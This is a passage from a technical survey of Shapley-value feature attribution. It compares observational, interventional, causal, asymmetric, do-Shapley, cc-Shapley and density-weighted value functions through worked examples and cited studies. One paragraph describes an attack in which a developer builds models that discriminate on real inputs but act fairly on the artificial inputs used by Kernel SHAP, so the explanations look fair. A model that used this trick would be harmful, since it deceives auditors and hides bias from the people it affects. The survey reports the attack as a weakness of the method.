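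Rozenfeld goes further and calls the observational approach fundamentally unsound. In the two-feature example, suppose a cause always receives its credit before its effect. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, then $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then $x_2$ gets 0.8 and $x_1$ gets 0.2. The observational credits, 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$, are the averages of these two cases. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning treats every correlation as causation in both directions at once. This is a good reason not to read observational credits as effects, but the objection doesn't apply when an analyst wants to know how much information $x_2$ carries about the output, because that isn't a causal question.

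### Axioms for the model instead of the game

Sundararajan and Najmi also reject conditioning, but on axiomatic grounds. They restate Shapley's axioms as conditions on the model $f$ and check which value functions satisfy them. They add two conditions. *Affine scale invariance* requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the credits unchanged. *Demand monotonicity* requires that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it never lowers that feature's credit.

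Observational credits can violate demand monotonicity. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $f=100x_1+x_2$ and the data points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the output, yet when $x_1=1$ it lowers the observational credit of $x_2$ from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because $x_2=0$ guarantees $x_1=1$ in these data, so observing $x_2=0$ raises the expected output. The interventional credit rises from −0.67 to 0.33, consistent with demand monotonicity.

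Their claim that observational credits also fail linearity is weaker. In their example, $x_2$ gets 22.5 for the model $x_2^2$ and nothing for the model $x_1$, but 13.25 for the sum of the two models. This happens only because they leave the unused feature out of the game for each separate model. If both features are players in every game, $x_2$ gets 11.25 for $x_2^2$ and 2 for $x_1$, which add up to 13.25.

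The single-baseline version satisfies all the conditions, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, apart from some technical requirements, it is the only method that does. Averaging over many baselines preserves most of the conditions but can break symmetry. Take $f=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equal 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and 1 otherwise. At the input (2, 2) the credits are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ when $p \neq q$ even though $f$ is symmetric in the two features. Janzing and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because the feature further from its average moves the output further from its average. That seems right if the aim is to explain why the output differs from its average.

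The uniqueness theorem takes the baseline as given, so it can't be used to choose one. It also depends on demand monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi show that replacing this condition with one about proportional credits makes Integrated Gradients the unique method instead. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For $f=(x_1+x_2)^3$, with a baseline of zero and the input (5, 1), the single-baseline Shapley credits are 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36.

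### What the background stands for

The background distribution determines what an interventional attribution explains, because the credits add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output over the background. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the credits for a whole background are the average of the credits from comparing the input with each baseline in it.

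Changing the background data can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose a linear credit model gives more points for higher income, and an applicant earns $40,000. If the background contains all applicants, who earn $35,000 on average, her income gets a positive attribution. If it contains only approved applicants, who earn $50,000 on average, her income gets a negative attribution. Both are correct, but a rejected applicant probably cares more about the second. *Do not explain without context* (2021) used a credit-scoring model to compare one applicant with all applicants, with those who defaulted, and with those who repaid. The importance of the features changed with each background.

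An analyst can use this flexibility deliberately. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on anything she cannot change, such as her age. Those features then get no credit, and the whole difference goes to features she might act on. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes a background of counterfactual cases, which are similar to the input but lead to a different decision. A single baseline is easier to interpret than a large background, but *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that someone still has to choose it.

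Analysts can also change the background by accident. Computing with a large background is slow, so software often uses a smaller one. A random sample of the training data gives an estimate of the credits for the full data, and the estimate improves with sample size. Cluster centres form a different background, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that they lead to different target values.

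### The two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, the fast method for tree-based models, has two versions. The interventional version estimates the value function defined above by running background cases through the trees. Its computing time grows with the number of background cases, and Filom and colleagues report that its documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000.

The older, *path-dependent* version needs no background data. It sends the input down the tree, following the matching branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training cases that went each way. Its developers meant this to approximate the observational value function, but the shares depend on the order of the splits.

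In this example, a model outputs 1 if the binary features $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal 1, and 0 otherwise. In the data, 45 percent of cases are (1, 1), 45 percent are (0, 0), and the other two combinations make up 5 percent each. One tree can compute this model by splitting on $x_1$ first, and another by splitting on $x_2$ first. The table gives the credits for the input (1, 1).

| Method | Credit of $x_1$ | Credit of $x_2$ |
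|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $x_1$ first | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $x_2$ first | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Observational, either tree | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The last two rows are equal only because this example treats the features symmetrically. The path-dependent credits match neither row, and they differ between two trees that give the same output for every input. Filom and colleagues prove that the discrepancy can persist however much data there is. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two equivalent trees that give the same feature credits of opposite sign. The path-dependent version is therefore a poor choice for explaining a model's predictions regardless of how its trees are laid out.

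### Removing a token from a prompt

For a language model, the players are usually words, sentences or *tokens*, the short pieces of text the model processes. Unlike a loan model, a language model accepts inputs of different lengths, so the analyst can delete the absent players. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, gave gpt-4.1-mini part of a patient's list of symptoms, asked for the most likely disease, and scored the answer by its similarity in meaning to the answer for the full list. Deletion suits this task because a shorter list is still a natural prompt. It works less well for running text, where deleting "not" from "not guilty" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning.

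*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) keeps a token's position and treats its content as unknown. The method considers every token in the vocabulary as a replacement and weights each by its probability given the rest of the prompt. If "France" were replaced in "The capital of France is", most of the weight would fall on other places. This applies the observational approach to text, although the score removes only one token at a time, which makes it closer to leave-one-out than to Shapley. The interventional counterpart would draw replacements by their overall frequency and would mostly produce nonsense.

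*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang et al., 2026) compares six ways to remove tokens from a model that answers questions about images. These include hiding tokens from the model's attention mechanism (attention masking), substituting an average token, and blacking out or blurring parts of the image. The paper uses the resulting Shapley values to score 100 questions, where a higher score means that the answer relied more on the text and less on the image. The other five methods ranked the questions much as attention masking did, with rank correlations of about 0.95 to 0.99. But the average score for wrongly answered questions ranged from 0.18 to −0.15, and was positive under three methods and negative under the other three. The ranking is therefore fairly safe to use, but the sign of the average depends too much on the removal method to be relied on.

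A second complication is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same coalition can have a different value each time. With two players, the credits add up to

$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)+v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\})-v(\varnothing)+v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})\bigr].$$

Normally $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ cancel, which leaves the total, $v(\{1,2\})-v(\varnothing)$. If the analyst runs the model again each time a coalition appears, the two copies of $v(\{1\})$ will generally differ, so they no longer cancel and efficiency fails. Naudot and colleagues say that symmetry and the null player axiom still hold, but only in the sense that players with identical measured contributions get identical credits, and a player with no measured contribution gets none. But a symptom the model ignores will usually appear to change the answer slightly by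 chance, and will get some credit.

They fix this by running each coalition once and storing the result. This restores all three axioms and reduces the number of runs for $n$ players from about $n2^n$ to $2^n$. But the credits now explain one random set of answers, and a second analysis could give different credits. Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several answers for each coalition before storing the result would reduce the problem but would require more runs.

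### Inputs that could not exist

The main objection to the interventional value function is that it relies on the model's output for cases that do not occur, like the tiny flat with eight rooms. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives an example from a loan model whose inputs include an applicant's age and life stage. In the data, age determines life stage. To explain why the model rejected a 35-year-old, Kernel SHAP keeps his age and takes the absent features from other applicants, one of whom is 63. This produces a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older".

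Kernel SHAP gave life stage a credit of 0.23, the largest of any feature. When Lee and colleagues allowed only combinations that respect the link between age and life stage, life stage's credit fell to zero and age ranked first. They used every coalition and every background case in both calculations, so sampling error cannot explain the change. The 0.23 can still be accurate as a description of the function the model computes, since editing the life-stage field alone may well change the output.

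A small change to the two-feature example shows how much such inputs can matter. Let the output be $x_1$, plus 10 whenever $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$ by more than 3. With a correlation of 0.8, that happens in about one real case in a million. But when the analyst fixes $x_2=1$ and redraws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, it happens 2.3 percent of the time. This raises the interventional credit of $x_2$ at the input (1, 1) from 0 to 0.11.

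A dishonest developer can exploit this. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

Rozenfeld, who gives the example of a driver's licence holder under 16, regards this as a practical problem caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate poorly. On that view the interventional definition is still sound, and analysts can often reduce the problem. This defence works for someone who wants to know what the function does with any input, including inputs from a future population unlike the training data. It is less convincing when the aim is to explain a decision about a real applicant, because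 how the model treats impossible people is then irrelevant.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two formulations a catch-22, because the interventional one requires the model to extrapolate and the observational one requires a model of how all the features are related. The observational credits also depend on which features count as players. Suppose $f=x_1x_2$, the features are independent with mean zero, and both equal 1 in the input being explained. Each gets a credit of 1/2 under either formulation. Now add a third feature that is an exact copy of $x_2$ but is not used by the model. The observational credit of $x_1$ rises to 2/3, and $x_2$ and its copy get 1/6 each. The interventional credits remain 1/2 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the copy gets 0.

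Some of Kumar and colleagues' criticisms apply to both formulations. In one example, a person's score is $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is a standard normal feature. Someone with $x=1$ scores 2, the average score is 0, and the feature gets a credit of 2. She might take this as encouragement to raise $x$, but her score is already at its maximum, so any change to $x$ would lower it. With only one feature, the observational and interventional credits are the same. Both compare her score with the average, which is not enough to predict how her score would change if she changed $x$.

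## Causal value functions: letting a change spread through the features

When a loan applicant's income really rises, her savings will probably rise too. The interventional value function leaves out this further effect, and the causal value function includes it. The analyst sets the features in the coalition in the world, lets the effects spread to the other features along a causal graph, and averages the model's output:

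$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p\bigl(x_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr)\,dx_{\bar S}.$$

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues proposed this definition in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). It differs from the other two only in how the analyst draws the absent features. Conditioning on a feature changes what we expect of both its causes and its effects, but setting it changes only its effects. Janzing and colleagues also used the do-operator, but they applied it to the numbers fed into the model, which do not affect one another. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real features, so they need a causal graph.

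If the graph has no loops and no hidden common causes, the analyst works through it from causes to effects. The analyst keeps the features in $S$ at their set values and draws each absent feature from its distribution given its direct causes. This still gives one number per coalition, so Shapley's axioms hold and the credits add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output.

### The two-feature example under different graphs

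In the running example, the model is $f(x)=x_1$, the features have a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1. The credit for $x_2$ is half of $v(\{2\})$, which is now the average of $x_1$ after we set $x_2$ to 1.

If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 raises the average of $x_1$ to 0.8, so $x_1$ gets 0.6 and $x_2$ gets 0.4. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ leaves the average of $x_1$ at 0, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The credits are the same if a third variable causes both features, because setting $x_2$ does not change that variable, just as pushing down a barometer's needle does not bring a storm. Heskes and colleagues add a case in which the features influence each other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may do. Setting either one then changes the other, and the credits are again 0.6 and 0.4.

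All of these graphs can produce the same data. For every graph, the observational credits are 0.6 and 0.4 and the interventional credits are 1 and 0, because neither calculation uses it.

When $x_2$ causes $x_1$, $x_2$ gets credit even though the model still does not use it. This credit reflects a real effect, since changing $x_2$ in the world would change the model's output. Setting $x_2$ to 1 raises the average output by 0.8, but $x_2$ gets a credit of only 0.4 because in half of the orders $x_1$ is already fixed when $x_2$ is added. If $x_1$ were not a player, $x_2$ would get the full 0.8.

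### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues split each marginal contribution into two parts. When feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the *direct effect* is the change in average output from feeding $x_i$ to the model while the other absent features keep the distribution they had before. The *indirect effect* is the further change when those features respond to the new value:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_{S\cup i},X_{\text{rest}})\mid do(x_S)]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(x_S)]}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_{S\cup i},X_{\text{rest}})\mid do(x_{S\cup i})]-\mathbb{E}[f(x_{S\cup i},X_{\text{rest}})\mid do(x_S)]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

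Suppose $x_2$ causes $x_1$ and the model is now $f=x_1+x_2$. If $x_2$ joins first, it adds 1 directly and 0.8 through $x_1$. If it joins second, it adds only the direct 1. Its credit is the average, 1.4, which is a direct effect of 1 plus an indirect effect of 0.4, and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.6. Interventional credits contain only direct effects, because setting a feature never changes the absent ones.

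Heskes and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington from the date and the weather. They compared a day in October with a day in December, both with temperatures of about 13 °C and predictions of just over 6,000 rentals. The interventional credits were almost identical for the two days and went mainly to temperature. The causal credits also reflected the season, so they differed between the October day, which was cool for the month, and the December day, which was warm for the month.

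They consider the causal explanation more natural, citing psychological theories in which people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in the circumstances. That is plausible, but they did not test it on users.

### Changing the order of the players

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the observational value function $v$ and uses causal knowledge to restrict the orders in which players may join. An *asymmetric Shapley value* averages only over the allowed orders, typically those in which every known cause comes before its effects. The credits still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, but not symmetry.

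When $x_2$ causes $x_1$ in the running example, this gives 0.8 to $x_2$ and 0.2 to $x_1$, as in Rozenfeld's argument against conditioning. The table lists the credit each method gives to $x_1$ and then to $x_2$.

| Graph | Interventional | Observational | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
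| A shared cause | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Mutual influence | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |

The row for a shared cause shows a weakness of the asymmetric method. Neither feature causes the other, so the method doesn't restrict the order and gives the ordinary observational credits. As Heskes and colleagues point out, $x_2$ then gets credit even though changing it would affect neither $x_1$ nor the output. Analysts can also restrict the order while using the causal $v$, which would give credits of 1 and 0 in this row.

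Frye and colleagues applied a rough ordering to the features in census data. Their neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and they required age, sex, native country and race to join before the other features. Sex had a fairly small observational credit but the largest asymmetric credit, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. As with any observational credit, this does not show that the network uses the entry for sex.

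The order can also be reversed. In simulated college admissions, men and women applied to departments at different rates, and one department was harder to get into. Frye and colleagues treated choice of department as a legitimate reason for a difference in admissions, so they put department before gender in the order. Gender then got essentially no credit when department explained the whole gap, but it got some credit in a second simulation, where men also benefited from referrals that did not appear in the data.

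This test depends on the rest of the graph. Suppose test scores also influenced the choice of department. Gender would then be associated with test scores among applicants to the same department, and gender could get credit even if admissions depended only on department and test score.

Time series have an obvious order. For a model that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps, Frye and colleagues added the steps in time order when computing the credits. These asymmetric credits fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary credits stayed spread over the whole second. Each recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so the early steps are not special. The asymmetric credits fell because later steps add little once the earlier ones are known, which Frye and colleagues confirmed by retraining models on the first part of the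 signal.

### Giving credit to arrows

When $x_2$ affects the output through $x_1$, any method that divides a single total between them needs a rule for crediting the shared route. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this by giving credit to the arrows of the causal graph. It adds the model's output to the graph, then compares the input with a baseline. An "absent" arrow passes on the baseline value of its cause, and a "present" arrow passes on the current value.

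The algorithm starts from the features that have no causes and passes their new values along one path at a time. When a new value reaches the output, every arrow on its path gets credit for the change in the output. The final credits are averages over the possible orders. The credit flowing into a feature equals the credit flowing out, and the credits on the arrows that cross any cut between the sources and the output add up to the same total.

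In the running example, let $x_2$ cause $x_1$, so that $x_1$ is 0.8 times $x_2$ plus an independent remainder, which is 0.2 for this input. With a baseline of zero, the flow is as follows:

$$x_2\;\xrightarrow{\;0.8\;}\;x_1\;\xrightarrow{\;1\;}\;f\qquad\qquad\text{remainder}\;\xrightarrow{\;0.2\;}\;x_1$$

A cut next to the model gives the interventional credits, which are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. A cut next to the sources gives the asymmetric credits, which are 0.8 for $x_2$ and 0.2 for the part of $x_1$ that doesn't come from $x_2$. The two sets of credits are compatible because they describe different points on the same route from the sources to the model, but adding them together would count the 0.8 twice.

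Wang and colleagues applied the method to a model of mortality risk based on health survey data. In one case, they compared a person aged 40 with a baseline person aged 35. The extra five years had an interventional credit of 0.10 and an asymmetric credit of 0.16, but an observational credit of −0.26, as if age were protective. The observational credit was negative partly because the person's low serum magnesium suggested someone older than 40, so learning the true age lowered the predicted risk. The credit correctly describes this change in expectations, but interpreting it as the effect of ageing would be badly misleading.

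Shapley Flow also recovered every direct and indirect effect without error in tests on linear models. This confirms that the algorithm works as intended, but it is weak evidence against other methods, because the tests measured exactly the quantities that Shapley Flow computes.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also treat arrows as players. Their method, DAG-SHAP, changes the value one feature passes to another without disturbing the other arrows. It aims to credit each feature for the part of its value that it did not inherit from its causes, while still letting it gain from cooperation with its effects. Asymmetric values rule out that cooperation because a cause always joins before its effects.

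Sun and colleagues object that Shapley Flow gives such independent contributions only to features with no causes. This is true of the basic graph, but in their experiments Wang and colleagues address it by adding a separate noise source for every feature, like the remainder in the diagram. Sun and colleagues also object that causal Shapley values set a feature to a value its causes may not have produced. Intervening on a feature means doing this, so the objection applies only if the goal is to explain how the input actually came about.

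### Explaining the outcome in the world

All the methods so far explain a model's output. *do-Shapley*, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, explains the outcome itself. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, write its value function as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is a real event or quantity, such as a storm or a patient's pain. Suppose a model predicts storms from the barometer described earlier. It gives a 36 percent chance when the needle is low, against an average of 14 percent. The causal credit of the needle is 22 percentage points, since the model's output depends on the needle. Its do-Shapley credit is zero, because moving the needle does not affect the weather.

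The two formulations agree if the features cause the outcome, no hidden variable confounds their relationship, and the model predicts the outcome correctly. This may be why people often confuse them. Even *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives "causal Shapley value" as another name for do-Shapley.

Witter and colleagues found a way to compute these values exactly without evaluating every coalition. Take three variables in a chain:

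$$x_1\;\longrightarrow\;x_2\;\longrightarrow\;x_3\;\longrightarrow\;Y$$

Setting $x_1$ or $x_2$ has no effect on $Y$ once $x_3$ is set, so the four coalitions that contain $x_3$ have the same value. The two that contain $x_2$ but not $x_3$ also share a value, so the eight coalitions have only four different values. Witter and colleagues call a coalition *irreducible* if each of its members has a route to $Y$ that no other member blocks. Dropping the blocked members from any coalition gives an irreducible coalition with the same value.

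The algorithm starts with all the variables and finds the unblocked ones. Removing any one of these gives the largest coalition in another group, and repeating this step reaches every group. The algorithm evaluates each group once and multiplies the result by the combined Shapley weight of the group's coalitions, so the running time grows with the number of irreducible sets. A chain of 20 variables has 21 such sets, counting the empty set, compared with about a million coalitions. On 156 real data sets, with graphs learned from the data, the number of irreducible sets was often far below the maximum.

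The saving disappears if every variable has its own arrow into $Y$, because no variable then blocks another. This limits the method's use for explaining models. A model's output depends directly on every feature the model uses, so if it uses all its inputs, every coalition is irreducible.

Even with a correct graph, $v(S)$ may not be *identifiable*, meaning that the graph and the data together do not determine it. Witter and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden variable $u$ that affects both $x$ and $y$. In one world, $x=u$ and $y=x-u+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. In another, $x=u$ and $y=\varepsilon$. The data look the same in both because $x-u$ is always zero, but setting $x$ to 1 raises the average of $y$ by 1 in the first world and leaves it unchanged in the second.

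Witter and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect on $Y$ of setting each single variable is identifiable. Roughly, the ambiguity comes from hidden causes that a variable shares with something downstream. Setting further variables cuts the arrows into them and creates no ambiguity that was absent from all the single effects. Although do-Shapley uses the effects of many coalitions, an analyst with 20 variables therefore needs only 20 checks, all done before the computation starts. Previously, an analyst could find one unidentifiable coalition late in the process and have to discard everything.

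### Predicting a cause from its effects

do-Shapley is of little use when the features are consequences of the outcome. A blood test can help to diagnose diabetes although the test result does not cause the disease, so do-Shapley gives the result no credit. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, want to keep this kind of predictive importance while removing misleading associations.

In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test. Diabetes ($Y=1$) affects 15 percent of patients, and the glucose reading is

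$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and $U$ is noise with standard deviation 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose:

$$C\;\longrightarrow\;G\;\longleftarrow\;Y$$

A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a *collider*. Conditioning on a collider makes its causes informative about each other. If we know a patient's glucose is high, learning that they ate a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because the breakfast explains the reading. This association between independent causes is called *collider bias*.

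Consider a patient with $G=140$ and $C=100$. The glucose reading alone raises the probability of diabetes from 15 to 61 percent, and learning about the breakfast lowers it to 2 percent. The ordinary calculation, with $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_S]$, gives breakfast a credit of

$$\tfrac12(0.15-0.15)+\tfrac12(0.02-0.61)\approx-0.30.$$

Someone could easily conclude that large breakfasts protect against diabetes.

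Martin and Haufe's *causal context* Shapley values treat the feature they are assessing differently from the rest of the coalition. They condition on the first and set the others:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_j,do(x_S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(x_S)]\Bigr).$$

To assess breakfast, the analyst now sets glucose instead of observing it. This cuts the arrows into $G$, so breakfast carries no information about diabetes and gets zero credit. To assess glucose, the analyst sets breakfast. Breakfast has no causes in the graph, so setting it is the same as observing it, and glucose keeps its ordinary credit. The table shows the credits for this patient under four formulations. The causal row uses the true probability of diabetes given both features as the model.

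| Formulation | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | −0.30 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| Causal, for the model | −0.35 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the last row, the patient's probability of diabetes fell by 13 percentage points, but the cc-Shapley credits add up to an increase of 17. The credits violate efficiency because they don't come from a value function. The method treats a feature as observed while the analyst assesses it and as set when it belongs to the coalition, so a coalition has no single value. An analyst can use these credits to ask which features are relevant to the outcome, but not to divide a prediction among the features.

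Martin and Haufe call the negative causal credit for breakfast false, which it would be as a claim about what prevents diabetes. But it accurately describes the model, since a good diagnostic model should lower its estimate when a large breakfast can explain a high reading.

Their other examples include complete reversals of sign. In a simulation where a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, the ordinary credits gave a high index a negative sign, because two measures of blood sugar acted as colliders. cc-Shapley restored the positive sign. Their only real data are measurements of proteins in cells, which they used to predict the level of the protein PKA. High levels of PKC, another protein, had a slightly positive association with PKA on their own, but mixed or negative ordinary credits. cc-Shapley kept the association positive. For a third protein, P38, many high readings had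 negative ordinary credits, and cc-Shapley again stayed closer to the simple association.

The protein results come from simulated data. Martin and Haufe took a published causal graph and, for each protein, fitted a model that predicts its level from its direct causes in the graph. They then simulated data from these models and computed both sets of credits on it. The experiment shows that the choice of method matters in a realistic graph, but it does not independently confirm that PKC's positive sign is correct.

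### When the graph is partial or wrong

The main objection to causal methods is that analysts rarely know the causal graph, and the running example shows that data alone may not reveal it.

Heskes and colleagues therefore have the analyst sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order, instead of specifying a full graph. For the bike rentals, the long-term trend came first, then the season, then the weather. For each group, the analyst also states whether its features are related because they share a cause or because they influence one another. Setting one feature changes the others in its group if they influence one another, but not if they only share a cause. The software package *shapr* computes causal values from this information, and asymmetric values from the ordering alone.

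An analyst who knows nothing about the causal order of the features can put them all in one group, but must still assume either that they share a cause or that they influence each other. Heskes and colleagues show that the first assumption gives the interventional credits and the second gives the observational ones. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that methods without a causal graph make causal assumptions implicitly. This argument is persuasive if the credits are meant to describe effects in the world, but it doesn't apply to an analyst who uses interventional credits only to describe how the model responds to its inputs.

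Mistakes in the graph can distort the credits. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ but the analyst draws the arrow the other way, the causal credit of $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.4 and its asymmetric credit from 0 to 0.8. The asymmetric credits can also change when the analyst adds an arrow that should make no difference. Heskes and colleagues used a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. With independent inputs and an output of 1, each input gets 1/4. Adding an arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ with no actual effect leaves the causal credits unchanged, but the asymmetric credits jump to 0 and 1/2. Simulations with trained neural networks showed the same jump. This supports their claim that the causal version is more robust to a superfluous arrow, though not to a reversed one.

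Learning the graph from data works under favourable conditions. Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and an outcome, and used the DirectLiNGAM algorithm to recover the graphs. They measured how adding a second feature changed the importance of the first. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the first feature's importance considerably, while setting it left the importance almost unchanged. But the simulated data had linear relationships, non-normal noise and no hidden common causes, as the algorithm requires.

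There is less evidence from real data. Witter and colleagues treated their learned graphs as the truth and left the effect of errors to future work. Wang and colleagues drew the graph for their health survey themselves and call it an oversimplification. Frye and colleagues advise users to include only causal relationships that an expert has verified, since wrong ones would cancel the benefit. When experts disagree, an analyst can compute the credits under each plausible graph and report the range. In the running example, the causal credit of $x_2$ would range from 0 to 0.4, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

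## Value functions that favour realistic inputs or drop expectations

Causal value functions need a causal graph, which analysts often lack. One other line of research keeps the intervention but gives unrealistic inputs little or no weight, because a model's behaviour on such inputs can distort an interventional attribution. Another stops averaging the model's output and tests whether the known features guarantee the prediction.

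### Multiplying the output by the density

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, start from the single-baseline version of the interventional value function. They multiply the model's output by $p$, the density of the data at the same input:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}).$$

This is the *joint baseline* value function. The density is close to zero for combinations that hardly ever occur, so the model's output for them barely affects the value. A second version averages over many baselines $x'$.

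Sundararajan and Najmi placed their conditions on the attribution. Yeh and colleagues place theirs on $v$ itself, and most of them mention the density as well as the model:

- Linearity: $v$ is linear in the model and in the density.
- Symmetry: two features are interchangeable if the model, the density, the input and the baseline all treat them alike.
- Dummy player: a feature that affects neither the model nor the density adds nothing to any coalition.
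- Null player: $v(\varnothing)$ depends only on the output and the density at the baseline.
- Efficiency: the total to divide is $f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x')$.
- Set relevance: $v(S)$ depends only on inputs in which the features in $S$ have their known values.
- Robustness: if $|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\varepsilon$ for every input, the values of a coalition under the two models differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$.

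The joint baseline is the only value function that satisfies all seven conditions, and the proof does not need efficiency. The usual alternatives fail the robustness condition. The single-baseline version ignores the density. The observational version divides by the density of the known features, so when the values of those features are rare, it averages only low-density inputs. But the robustness condition measures a change in the model by its size times the density, and the joint baseline measures the output the same way. The theorem therefore does little to support the method for anyone who doubts that this is the right measure.

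In the two-feature example, where $f(x)=x_1$ and the correlation is 0.8, suppose the baseline is zero. The density is 0.152 at the input (1, 1) and 0.066 at (1, 0). The coalition values are therefore 0.152 for both features together, 0.066 for $x_1$ alone, and 0 for $x_2$ alone and for the empty coalition. This gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.109 and $x_2$ a credit of 0.043. The unused feature $x_2$ gets 28 percent of the total because $x_1=1$ is more plausible when $x_2=1$ than when $x_2=0$.

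*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) objects that these credits explain the product $f(x)p(x)$ and not the model. Its example has two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2-x_2^2/2)$, so $x_1$ cancels out of the product. All the credit then goes to $x_2$, although the model uses only $x_1$.

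Yeh and colleagues' results on photographs fit this objection. They removed the pixels with the largest credits first and measured how quickly the output, and the output times the density, fell. A smaller area under the curve means a faster fall. For the output times the density, the joint baseline had the smallest area, at 0.207, compared with 0.270 for the single baseline and 0.348 for an observational surrogate. For the output alone, the single baseline had the smallest area, at 0.504, compared with 0.549 for the joint baseline.

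The method did better at the task it was designed for. Yeh and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data and made it depend on sex. They compared it with a second network that gave the same predictions on more than 99 percent of test cases but behaved differently on unrealistic inputs. In the second network, the interventional credit for sex turned negative and the observational credits fell by more than half, while the joint baseline credit barely changed. For one of the two observational estimates, however, they had altered the surrogate that estimates $v(S)$, so the fall in that credit shows a weakness of the estimate more than of the definition.

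Estimating the density requires another model, so Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to tell real data from generated inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability $c$ of being real, the density there is proportional to $c/(1-c)$. The classifier took 74 seconds to train on the photographs, compared with 2,976 seconds for the surrogate. But explaining one image took about 1,800 seconds with either method, so the training time saved is less than the time needed to explain two images. Sarpong and Commey add that staying close to the data also creates less visible work, because someone has to check that the extra model is valid.

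### Leaving out unrealistic inputs

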